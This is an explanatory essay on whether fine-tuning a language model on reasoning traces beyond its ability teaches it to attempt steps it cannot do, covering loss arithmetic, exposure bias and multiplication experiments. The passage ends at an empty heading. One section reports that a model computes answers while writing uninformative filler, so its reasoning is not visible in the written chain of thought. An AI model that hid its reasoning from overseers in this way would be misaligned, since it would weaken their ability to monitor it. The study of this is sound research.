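# When Fine-Tuning Data Exceeds What a Model Can Do

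## The claim and the training method it concerns

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an already trained language model on example questions and answers. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, keep to a required format, or write out its reasoning before it answers. The model usually improves at the task in the examples, but sometimes it ends up worse than before, and researchers have offered several explanations. According to the capability-gap account, the examples contain steps that the model cannot perform, so it learns to attempt them without learning how to carry them out.

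The plainest published version of this account is a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site, from about 30 November 2025. A user called hereme888 had cited a study in which fine-tuning lowered a model's scores in mathematics and programming. Another user, ACCount37, replied that the reason is often a gap between the data and the model's capabilities. If the worked solutions assume that the model can multiply ten-digit numbers, the model will not learn to do so from them, ACCount37 wrote: "It'll learn to attempt 10 digit multiplication, and it'll fail." ACCount37 compared this to forcing someone who has never used chopsticks to eat with them, since the person will try but lacks the skill.

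ACCount37 cited no experiment. The argument is still specific enough to test, but testing it requires some detail about the training method.

### How supervised fine-tuning works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the main effort to scale up this stage to 2020–2023.

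SFT keeps the same exercise and changes the text. Take an example with a question x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, adds up the negative log-likelihood of each token of the answer:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the example. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, 0.5 adds about 0.7, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. After each small batch of examples, the training program shifts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely.

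The sum weights every token of the answer equally. A token that carries part of a product counts as much as the word "therefore", and there is no extra term for whether the final answer is right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts SFT's per-token loss with reinforcement learning (RL), the other common way to train a model after pretraining. In RL, the model writes a whole solution itself and gets a single number at the end, often just success or failure.

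The formula also has the model predict each token from the *correct* preceding text, which researchers call teacher forcing. Even if the model would have got the third token wrong, during training it is given the right one before it predicts the fourth. When the model is in use, it has to continue from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

A trace is a written-out solution, with its intermediate steps, that serves as a training example. For 347 × 26, one trace might work out 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, then add the two to get 9,022. Another might write 9,022 straight away. Both are correct, but a model can reproduce the first with two easier products and an addition, while the second requires the whole multiplication in one step. An unmastered skill is an operation that the trace uses without spelling it out and that the model cannot yet perform reliably. Whether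 a trace is too hard therefore depends on how much of the working it shows, as well as on the difficulty of the problem.

The teacher is the person or model that writes the traces, and the student is the model that trains on them. The student's starting baseline is its score before the fine-tuning under study. Many studies start with a model that its developers have already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the baseline includes the effects of that earlier training.

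### Three claims in one

ACCount37's few sentences contain three claims, and each could be true without the others.

1. The student takes up the attempt. After training it writes the hard step more often than it did before.
2. The student does not acquire the skill. When it writes the hard step on new problems, it gets the step right no more often than before.
3. The student ends below its starting baseline on the task as a whole.

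A researcher can check the first by counting attempts and the second by marking them. The third needs a comparison with the untouched model, and it does not follow from the other two. Some arithmetic makes this clear. Let *a* be the share of problems on which the student makes the attempt, *q* its success rate when it does, and *r* its success rate when it does something else, such as working in smaller steps. Its score is then *aq* + (1 − *a*)*r*. If training raises the share of attempts from *a*₀ to *a*₁ and leaves both success rates alone, the score changes by

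$$(a_1 - a_0)(q - r)$$

This is negative only when *q* is smaller than *r*, so the new habit does damage only if it replaces something that worked better. If a student solves 60% of problems in its old way and 10% in the new one, raising the share it attempts in the new way from 10% to 90% lowers its score from 55% to 15%. The first two claims can also hold in full for a student that could not solve the problems in any way, but its score stays at zero. Ten-digit multiplication may well be such a case for a model that has no calculator and no reliable longer method. The chopsticks comparison includes a better alternative, because most people who cannot use chopsticks can use a fork.

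The comment also uses "can't" to mean both that the student cannot do something yet and that it cannot learn it from this data. The first meaning is not by itself a reason to expect failure, because every useful training example goes at least a little beyond what the student already does reliably. People who have never held chopsticks can't use them yet either, but they learn with practice. ACCount37's stronger claim, that the model wouldn't learn multiplication from the traces, needs the second meaning, and a low starting baseline is not evidence for it. Only a training run can show it, preferably several with different amounts of data, to see whether accuracy on the skill itself changes. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* reports one such failure, in which models of 2 to 12 layers scored under 1% on four-digit by four-digit multiplication after standard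 fine-tuning. That finding covers one skill and one kind of training data, and it does not carry over to every skill a student lacks.

ACCount37's one hedge was the word "often", so a case of harm with some other cause would not refute the comment, though it would bear on how frequently the claim holds.

### The study behind the exchange

The exchange probably belongs to the Hacker News discussion of *RL is more information inefficient than you thought*, an essay that compares RL with supervised learning. Another user, cubefox, pointed out that "supervised learning" in the essay meant pretraining, not SFT, a distinction the thread tended to lose. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) is the study that hereme888 brought up. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that train a small set of numbers and leave the rest of the model frozen. The best known,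 LoRA, adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices to some of the model's weight matrices. Belanec and colleagues applied seven such methods to one model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, on 27 datasets.

Six of those datasets cover mathematics or code. The mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers. The code scores use CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference program, taking some account of syntax, without running either one.

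| Dataset | What the model had to write | Before | After LoRA | Methods, of seven, that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | a worked solution with a marked final number | 79.2 | 69.1 | 7 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | a single equation | 56.7 | 88.0 | 2 |
| MathQA (multiple choice) | one letter | 26.8 | 49.4 | 3 |
| Conala | Python code | 31.2 | 28.9 | 7 |
| CodeAlpacaPy | Python code | 32.7 | 35.0 | 5 |
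| APPS | Python code | 21.6 | 20.7 | 7 |

hereme888's summary, that fine-tuning degraded the model's reasoning on math and code, is about half right. Scores on three datasets fell under every method, and scores on the other three rose under LoRA. They rose most where the model only had to give an equation or a letter, and part of that gain probably came from learning the answer format. Before training, the model scored lower on SVAMP, which Belanec and colleagues class as simple problems, than on GSM8K. This is hard to explain unless the model had trouble answering with a single equation.

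The drop on GSM8K matters most for the capability-gap account. The test has 1,319 problems, so a fall from 79.2% to 69.1% means the model solves about 133 fewer, far more than chance in the choice of problems would explain. The code results are weaker evidence. Some of the drops are under one point, CodeBLEU does not test whether a program works, and the repeated runs used to measure variation across random seeds did not include any of the code datasets or GSM8K.

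### The objections, checked against the paper

hereme888 answered ACCount37 that the untrained model had outscored the fine-tuned ones on these very tasks, so at least part of the skill was already there. On GSM8K this is a good objection. A model that solves four fifths of the problems before training is not in the position of someone who has never held chopsticks. There is one way to rescue the capability-gap account. The model may solve the problems through many small steps, while the solutions in the dataset take bigger ones. In that case it has mastered the problems but not the steps as the traces write them. To test this, somebody would have to see where in the fine-tuned model's solutions the errors fall, and Belanec and colleagues report only scores. A simpler possibility is that the style of the solutions was unfamiliar to the model, with no missing skill involved.

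hereme888's own explanation was that LoRA and similar methods overwrite delicate reasoning circuits in order to satisfy the demand for format. The paper's numbers count against the overwriting part. Prompt tuning leaves every weight of the model as it was and trains only a block of 100 artificial tokens in front of the question. With this method GSM8K still fell, to 73.6. Three other methods, which train quite different parts of the network (bias terms, normalisation layers, and scaling factors on internal signals), all ended at exactly 68.3, within a point of LoRA. When such different interventions land so close together, the likelier cause is something they share, such as the training examples, the settings or the way of scoring.

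Belanec and colleagues suggest that RL or instruction tuning may suit long reasoning problems better, and that their methods may train too few parameters to improve reasoning. Their own results fit the second explanation poorly. P-Tuning trained about 53 million parameters and dropped to 49.2 on GSM8K, while BitFit trained 163,840 and reached 68.3. The study also did not include full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, so it cannot separate the effect of parameter-efficient methods from the effect of SFT in general. Unless otherwise specified, it used the same learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each training step, for all seven methods. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at a range of learning rates for each, so that a badly chosen rate would not distort the comparison.

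A third participant, yorwba, suspected a fault in how the study chose which version of each model to test. Belanec and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for validation, trained for ten epochs (passes through the data), measured the validation loss after every 5% of training, and kept the version with the lowest loss. yorwba thought that the untrained model was not among the candidates, so the first candidate came after half an epoch, when poorly chosen settings could already have damaged the model. The first measurement did come after half an epoch, which on GSM8K is about 3,400 examples, or 840 updates of four examples each, and the paper's description does not mention the untrained model as a candidate. But the learning rate was still rising at that point and took a full epoch to reach its maximum, so the early updates were gentler than yorwba's remark might suggest.

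yorwba also expected a dramatic fall in test scores to show up as a fall in validation performance. That would be reasonable if the study had measured accuracy on the validation set, but it measured loss, which records how probable the model finds the reference solutions, word by word. A fine-tuned model can easily do better on that measure and still get more answers wrong, because it has learned the layout and phrasing of the solutions. If that is what happened, adding the untrained model to the candidates would have changed nothing: its loss would have been higher, and the selection would have passed it over. yorwba noted that the paper has no training curves, so the matter stays open. A falling loss alongside falling accuracy is also what the capability-gap account predicts, which means that the GSM8K result is compatible with the account without being much evidence for it.

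hereme888 had begun by asking whether RL is needed to preserve the model's reasoning, and ACCount37's answer was "Not necessarily." The two methods do differ in a relevant way. The usual RL objective for language models, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* sets it out, is the reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the one that training started from. The SFT loss above has no such term. Nothing in it holds the student to what it could do before, whether or not the traces are too hard.

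## How training on each token can teach an attempt without the skill

Some tokens in a trace set up a step, such as stock phrases like "so the product is", the equals sign and the layout of the working. Other tokens give a result, such as the digits after the equals sign. Set-up tokens hardly change from one trace to the next, so a student can learn to predict them from a few examples, whatever the numbers in the question. To predict the result tokens, it has to do the calculation.

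Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, found a way to make a similar distinction automatically. Their data taught models to call software tools. They paired each question in 1% of the data with the answer to a different question, and trained a model on the mismatched pairs. The model could learn stock phrases from these pairs, but nothing that depended on the question. They classed a token as boilerplate if this model's loss on it was lower than the original model's, and as reasoning otherwise. In ordinary fine-tuning, the reasoning tokens typically kept the higher loss. When a trace named a function in its reasoning and again in the command below, the method classed the second mention as boilerplate, because a model can copy it. A product in an arithmetic trace is likewise hard to predict only where it first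 appears.

### The loss on a digit that the student cannot compute

Suppose a trace has reached "so the product is" and the student cannot work out the next digit. It can still learn that a digit comes next. If all ten digits look equally likely, the student minimizes its average loss by giving each a probability of 0.1, which results in a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A confident guess gives a higher average loss. With 0.9 on one digit and the rest shared equally, the loss is 0.105 one time in ten and 4.5 the other nine times, which averages 4.06. Training therefore pushes the student towards equal probabilities.

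An even spread of probability across the digits doesn't help when the model is in use, because the student has to write one digit. The software running the model picks one, at random or by a tiny margin, and the text doesn't show how uncertain the choice was. Because every trace also has a digit at this point, fine-tuning makes everything else less likely there, including an admission that the student can't do the sum or the start of a slower method that it can manage.

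The following table gives illustrative numbers for a trace of 200 tokens. Sixteen of the tokens are the digits of a product that the student cannot compute, with one token per digit. Before fine-tuning, the student gives half of its probability at each of those 16 positions to something other than a digit.

| State of the student | Loss per set-up token | Loss per digit | Average over the trace | Chance of a correct product |
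|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.16 | about 10⁻²¹ |
| Has learned the form only | 0.02 | 2.303 | 0.20 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Has learned the form and the multiplication | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 73% |

An average loss of 0.20 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 82% for the right token, which looks like a good fit. By then the average loss has fallen by more than four fifths of the possible amount, but the student has learned no multiplication. The 16 digits are 8% of the tokens and account for 91% of the remaining loss. The illustration slightly understates what a student would learn, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors and is easy to get. A real student's chance of writing the whole product correctly would be higher than 10⁻¹⁶ but still close to zero.

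Average losses of this size occur in practice, and they are a poor guide to how good the student is. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned four models on two sets of reasoning traces for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both openly available reasoning models, and all of them reached the right answer. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, yet all four students did better on average after training on gpt-oss. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 50.5% on five tests after training on the gpt-oss traces and 29.5% after training on the DeepSeek traces. About 75% of the tokens in the DeepSeek traces had a loss below 0.1 by the end of training, which pulled the average down.

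Their other finding complicates the split between set-up and result. The tokens with the highest loss were mostly words such as "Perhaps", "Wait" and "Thus", which turn the reasoning in a new direction, and were rarely tokens inside a step. This is probably because many words could reasonably open the next sentence, so even a student that reasons as well as the teacher can't predict which one the teacher chose, whereas a digit of a product has only one correct value. A high loss is therefore a sign of a missing skill only where a single token would be right, so the tokens must be sorted before the loss can be used to judge the skill.

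*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the best example of a student that clearly learned the form without the skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gets some arithmetic problems right if it first writes filler, such as counting from 1 to 100 or a row of ellipses. The useful computation happens inside the network while it writes. Researchers fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-235B, on these outputs. It learned to write the filler and its accuracy rose, but it was just as accurate when it answered without the filler. This held whether they trained it on the whole output or only on the answer, and whether they used all the problems or only those that Opus had solved.

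In that experiment, the attempt neither helped nor harmed the student. The experiment is also an extreme case, because the filler contains no information about the calculation, whereas the digits of a product at least give the student the correct result.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

A student can also fail at a long solution even when it can do each step fairly well. Teacher forcing gives it correct intermediate results to work from during training, but in use it has to rely on its own. If it is calculating 347 × 26 and writes 2,092 instead of 2,082 for 347 × 6, it will get 9,032 instead of 9,022 even if it does the addition correctly.

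Researchers in robotics had met this problem long before. Their name for training a controller to copy an expert's recorded actions is behaviour cloning, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how badly it can go. Take a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the learner departs from the expert's action, measured in the situations that the *expert* gets into. If J is the expected total cost, π the learner and π* the expert, then

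$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of T because it assumes the worst case. The learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and after a mistake it may be in a situation the expert never showed it, where it could incur the full cost at every remaining step. With 200 steps and an ε of 0.001, the bound allows up to 40 units of extra cost, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost does grow quadratically for some problems. But a learner that can recover from its mistakes stays well below the bound.

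Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, so the same limits apply to language models. When GPT-2 continued encyclopedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens, its accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit, did not reflect this growth because it averages over predictions that each follow correct text. These results come from a small, old model (117 million parameters, released in 2019), and continuing a passage is a different task from solving a problem.

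When a problem has one final answer, the number of later mistakes matters less than whether the student makes a first one that it does not repair. Teacher forcing correctly measures the chance of that first mistake, since everything before it is still right. With an error rate of 0.001 at each of 200 steps, that chance is about 18%. But the student gets no practice in recovering from mistakes unless the traces contain errors and corrections. This matters most for a student that has nearly mastered the steps. In the illustration with 16 unknown digits, by contrast, the product is wrong from the first digit nine times out of ten, so compounding errors add little to the failure rate.

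Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which they presented at a conference in 2011. The learner first trains on the expert's examples and then performs the task itself. For each situation that it gets into, the expert supplies the action it would have taken. Those corrections join the dataset, the learner trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Given enough rounds, unlimited examples in each and a suitably well-behaved loss, one of the resulting learners satisfies

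$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε_N is the error of the best learner of the available type on all the situations collected. Where mistakes are easy to repair, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. Later methods for language models also train on the student's own outputs. But DAgger does not supply a missing skill. If no learner of that type can compute the digit, ε_N stays high no matter how many corrections the expert gives.

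In more recent theory, the effect of text length depends on what the student can represent. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) first consider a student whose weights could be set to reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly. Ordinary next-token training then brings the student closer to the teacher as the data grows, and the guarantee does not get worse with longer texts. When no such setting exists, which is called misspecification, the error can grow with length. In the worst cases they study, the best available student is at a squared distance of ε² from the teacher, but next-token training produces one at a squared distance of roughly ε² times the number of tokens in the text, up to a fixed maximum. They also prove that no training objective that sums per-token losses can avoid growth in proportion to length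 in every case.

They give the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of misspecification, so their analysis is the nearest thing to a formal version of the capability-gap account. But misspecification requires that the student cannot represent the teacher's behaviour under any weights, which is different from merely not having learned the skill yet. It is hard to establish which of the two applies to a real language model and a real set of traces.

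### What a partly learned procedure does

The bounds above take the student's error rate as given. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) derives how the errors depend on the amount of trace data, in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. The task is to find D unknown weights from L noisy examples (linear regression). The teacher uses gradient descent, starting with every weight at zero and improving the estimate a little at each step. Its first K steps form the trace. The student is a simplified single layer of attention, the component through which language models combine information from different parts of a text. It learns to predict each next estimate from the examples and the current estimate. In use, it applies the learned step repeatedly to its own estimates, continuing beyond the K steps in the traces.

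Whether the student recovers the teacher's rule depends on two ratios. The first, α = L/D, is the number of examples per unknown. The second, φ = M(K − 1)/D, measures the amount of trace data, where M is the number of training tasks and K is the number of steps in each trace. If φ is greater than both 1 and 1/α, the student recovers the rule exactly and can continue correctly past the end of the traces. With 96 unknowns and more examples than unknowns in each task, this takes more than 96 tasks if the traces have two steps and more than 24 if they have five.

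With less data, the procedure can fail in two ways. In a direction about which the student has learned nothing, its estimate z grows by the same amount c at every step and nothing corrects it:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + c$$

After t steps the estimate is off by an amount proportional to t, so the squared error grows as t². In the other case, the student has learned an update that is wrong and multiplies the estimate by some factor r larger than 1 in size:

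$$z_{t+1} = r z_t + c$$

The error then grows exponentially. With r = 1.1, z reaches about 1,164 times c after 50 steps, compared with 50 times c when the error only adds up.

When each task has fewer examples than unknowns, more trace data can make the student worse before it makes it better. With very little data, the long-run error grows as t². With somewhat more, it grows exponentially, and with more still, it stays bounded until eventually the student has enough data to recover the rule. Takanami and Pehlevan explain that at the intermediate stage the student has learned to use its current estimate in the next step but not yet how to correct it. They found a similar rise and fall in error in two small attention models trained without most of the simplifications, though in one the two kinds of failure blended together.

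This proves, in one setting, that a half-learned procedure can do more damage than one the student has barely begun to learn. It also counts against the stronger reading of ACCount37's comment, because the student always learns the teacher's rule given enough traces. That fits with Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee for a capable student, which also depends on having enough data. However, the proof compares students with more and less training on the same procedure. The student has no older, better method to lose, so the proof can't show the fall below the starting baseline that the capability-gap account describes.

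### When the attempt lowers the score

For that kind of fall, the new approach has to replace a better one. Accuracy is A = a·s + (1 − a)·b, where a is the share of problems on which the student uses the approach in the traces, s its success rate with that approach and b its success rate otherwise. With s = 0.05 and b = 0.60, raising a from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts accuracy from 0.545 to 0.105. This keeps both success rates fixed, and real training can change them. Writing 0 for before and 1 for after, the full change is

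$$A_1 - A_0 = (a_1-a_0)(s_0-b_0) + a_1(s_1-s_0) + (1-a_1)(b_1-b_0)$$

In order, the terms are the change of habit, the improvement in the new skill, and any change in how well the old approach works. On the capability-gap account, the change of habit lowers accuracy and the skill improves too little to make up for it. If fine-tuning overwrites what the model could do before, as hereme888 suggested, the loss appears in the last term. Readers cannot distinguish these explanations if a study reports only total accuracy.

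The two success rates also have to come from comparable problems. If a student tries the new approach only where its old one would have failed, the switch can't lower its accuracy, even if s is tiny.

In the example, s would have to rise from 5% to about 54% for the student to break even. The argument is weakest on whether s can rise that far, because result tokens also provide a learning signal, and a strong one per token. With the standard loss, each example pushes up the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The value of 1 − p is 0.9 for an unknown digit and about 0.02 for a well-learned set-up token. In the 200-token illustration, the pushes from the 16 digits add up to 14.4 and those from the 184 other tokens to only about 3.6, so the signal from the phrasing does not overwhelm the signal from the digits.

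The pushes conflict because the correct digit is 7 in one example and 3 in the next. If nothing inside the network varies with the correct digit, the pushes cancel out and leave the even spread. The student may also memorise the training examples, which lowers the loss but doesn't help with new problems. If something in the network does vary with the correct digit, even weakly, the pushes can reinforce it, and s goes up.

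Ye and colleagues provide some evidence that this signal can be useful. In a second experiment, they gave more weight during training to whichever group of tokens had the larger loss, usually the reasoning tokens. The loss on those tokens fell further than under standard SFT, and the average score of LLaMA-3-8B on four tool-use tests rose from 52.5 to 59.3. The model could learn more from the harder tokens than standard SFT had taught it. Choosing a function and filling in its parameters is very different from multiplying large numbers, so the result does not apply directly to multiplication.

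Progress of this kind can be hard to see during training. If a product has 16 digits and each is right or wrong independently of the others, a student that gets 5% of products right gets about 83% of digits right, and one that gets 54% of products right gets about 96% of digits right. Improving from 5% to 54% would bring the student in the example back to break-even, but it lowers the average loss over a 200-token trace by only about 0.012 nats. Checking the products on new problems would show the improvement immediately.

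## Multi-digit multiplication, the standard example

ACCount37's example was ten-digit multiplication. Published training experiments use shorter numbers, mostly two to seven digits long. Students often fail on these too, and researchers have worked out why in some detail.

### How the digits of a product depend on each other

On paper, people work out a product from right to left. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, put the usual rule into formulas. Let a₀ be the last digit of the first number, a₁ the digit to its left, and so on, with b for the second number and c for the product. Then

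$$\hat{c}_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\, b_{k-i}, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k - 10\, r_k$$

The sum takes in every product of one digit from each number whose positions add up to k, with missing digits counted as 0. Adding r_{k−1}, the carry from the column on the right, gives the column total, ĉ_k. The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry for the next column. The first column has no carry coming in. For 347 × 26, the calculation looks like this:

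| Digit of the answer | Digit products | Their sum | Carry in | Column total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| c₁ | 4×6, 7×2 | 38 | 4 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| c₂ | 3×6, 4×2 | 26 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| c₃ | 3×2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The product 347 × 26 is 9,022. Only two digit products contribute directly to the hundreds digit, c₂, but the carry into it depends on the three products further right, so c₂ depends on five of the six. A small change to the last digit of 347 can change every digit of the answer. For example, 346 × 26 is 8,996.

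Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products, each of one digit from the first number and one from the second. The last digit of the answer depends on one of these products, the fourth from the right on ten, and the fifth on 13. In principle the leading digit depends on all 16, but the rough size of the numbers usually determines it. For example, 8,331 × 5,015 is a little more than 8,000 × 5,000, or 40 million, so it begins with a 4. Estimating doesn't help with the middle digits. When two ten-digit numbers are multiplied, the tenth digit from the right depends on 55 such products.

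### Training on bare answers

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. (The University of Chicago article mentioned in the first section is about this work.) They wrote every number with its last digit first, so that the model would produce the answer's digits in the order the carries arise. A two-layer model trained only on questions and final answers got about 1% of new multiplications right. Training for 60 epochs instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer model did no better.

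The two-layer model got about 81% of the individual digits right. If errors were independent across the eight digits, about 19% of the answers would be fully correct. The actual share was much lower because the model kept failing on the same digits. Its loss on the last two digits and the leading digit dropped almost to zero early in training, and its loss on the third digit from the right did so later. On the other four, c₃ to c₆, the loss levelled off and stayed there.

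The previous section argued that the digits of a product give a strong training signal because the student predicts them badly. This experiment had no stock phrases to compete with the digits, and once the model had learned the easy digits, all the remaining loss came from the four middle ones. Even so, the model did not learn the right calculation.

Bai and colleagues ran two tests to find out what was missing. In the first, they changed one digit of the question at random and measured how the model's preferences for each digit of the answer shifted. Its preferences for the middle digits did not shift as they should have when earlier digits of the question changed. In the second, they used a linear formula to estimate the column total from the model's internal state. The estimates were much less accurate than those from a model that had learned to multiply.

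### A model of the same size that succeeds

The successful model also had two layers and trained on the same problems, but its first examples included the intermediate steps, with each partial product and running total. At every epoch, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer were left. They took this method, called implicit chain of thought, from earlier work by co-author Yuntian Deng and others. After 13 epochs, the model solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

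They then examined how its attention heads make this possible. In the first layer, each head attends to only two digits at a time, one from each number, and stores information about the pair, in effect the digits' product, at the current position. In the second layer, when the model is about to write a digit of the answer, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs they need. For c₂, they attend to six positions, which together hold the three pairs that go directly into c₂ and the two that contribute most to the carry.

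The successful model also represents digits in a regular pattern. When its final-layer internal states are reduced to three dimensions, the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagonal face and the odd digits on the other. This shape arises when a few sine and cosine waves describe each digit, and six such terms account for 99% of the variation in a typical final state. Bai and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the failed model.

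To check their explanation, they went back to bare answers and added a second loss. From the output of each of two second-layer heads, a linear formula had to predict the column total ĉ_k at every digit of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8} \sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

Here L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, z is the prediction from head h, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this term, the two-layer model got 99% of products right, although it never saw written working. It learned the digits from both ends inwards, with c₅ last.

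So a two-layer network can represent four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training on bare answers doesn't find the right weights, even with six times as many layers. This failure is not misspecification, the case in the previous section where no setting of the weights would work. Both remedies work by giving the student intermediate values that bare answers leave out. The extra loss also requires the developer to know in advance which value the network needs, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their version fits only this task.

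For bare answers, the experiment supports ACCount37's claim that a student can practise multiplication without learning it. But Bai and colleagues trained all their models from random weights, even though they call this "standard fine-tuning". The models therefore had no arithmetic to lose and no general ability with numbers to build on, and their training data covered only about 0.1% of the 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers.

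### Multiplication without written steps in large models

Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which other researchers fine-tuned a model with two billion parameters and reached 95% accuracy. They present it as a failure because accuracy levelled off short of 100%, but it counts against the view that multi-digit multiplication is impossible to learn. For the capability-gap account, such a model has acquired most of the skill. However, Bai and colleagues do not describe the training examples, so the result does not establish that the model learned from answers alone.

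Many current models can multiply four-digit numbers in one step. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 13 models on the same 1,000 problems, with ten solved examples in the prompt and instructions to answer immediately. Scores ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, with GPT-5.5 at 98.5%, Llama 4 Maverick at 77.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 71.8%. The paper also reports, without giving scores, that most models solve over 90% of three-digit problems this way and that frontier models can't solve five-digit problems without writing out their reasoning. If that is right, ten-digit multiplication in one step is far beyond all of them.

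The scores depend heavily on the set-up. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it scored 90.6% instead of 99.3%, and 0% without the ten examples. A score of zero can therefore mean that a model doesn't respond in the expected way rather than that it lacks the skill. The researchers could not fully prevent GPT-5.5 and two other models from writing out their reasoning, so they discarded the answers that contained it, which may have left an easier set of problems.

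These scores do not show how the models learned to multiply. In the same study's one training run on the task, Qwen3-235B was trained with RL on four-digit multiplication. It wrote filler and then an answer, and was rewarded only for correct products. Its accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But before training, it had scored 69.6% with ten examples in the prompt. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from getting used to the task, with little change in its ability to multiply.

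### Traces that leave out a hard step

Written steps do not help if one of them is still too large for the model. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained networks with about 10.6 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables, first on ordinary English text and then on traces for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The multiplication traces split both numbers by place value, multiply each part of one by each part of the other, and add all the products in one step.

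Kasliwal shows one of these models' output for 983 × 43. The model correctly split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3 and got all six partial products right (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9), but it gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The same model solved 93% of additions of two numbers with up to three digits, so it could add two numbers but not six at once. Some traces require adding nine numbers. The model attempted every step in the trace and failed at the only one the trace did not break down, which is the pattern ACCount37 described.

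Four models trained on traces of this general kind with a staged curriculum got none of 25 multiplication problems right. Kasliwal tested two of them further on 1,000 problems, and they scored between 2.5% and 11.2%, depending on the model and the stage of training. A quarter of those problems were one-digit by two-digit, so the larger test was not demanding. In one model, extending training from 5,000 to 100,000 steps raised the addition score from 56% to 100%, but the multiplication score rose only from zero to two of the 25 problems.

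Kasliwal suggests writing the final sum as a chain of two-number additions, but did not test this. The division results make it plausible. In the original division traces, the model had to guess a large part of the quotient at once, and it solved 1 of 25 problems. Kasliwal replaced them with school-style long division, one digit at a time, and a model of the same design solved 14 of 25. On a larger test, the new model solved 260 of 300 problems with a one-digit divisor, but only 66 of 700 with a two-digit divisor, where finding each digit of the quotient takes a harder calculation. The order of the training material also changed, so the new format may not explain all of the improvement, and each result comes from a single training run.

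Kasliwal also found that the amount of training text matters. In an early version of the training, each problem sat in its own block, which was mostly padding, and this cut the useful text from 5.12 million tokens to about 900,000. Accuracy was 1% instead of 40% across all four operations, and 4% instead of 84% on addition. The model still produced properly formatted traces, so it had learned the form of a solution before it had the skill. Anyone testing it at this point would have seen it attempt addition and fail, even though more of the same kind of material was enough to teach it.

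### Practising the parts first

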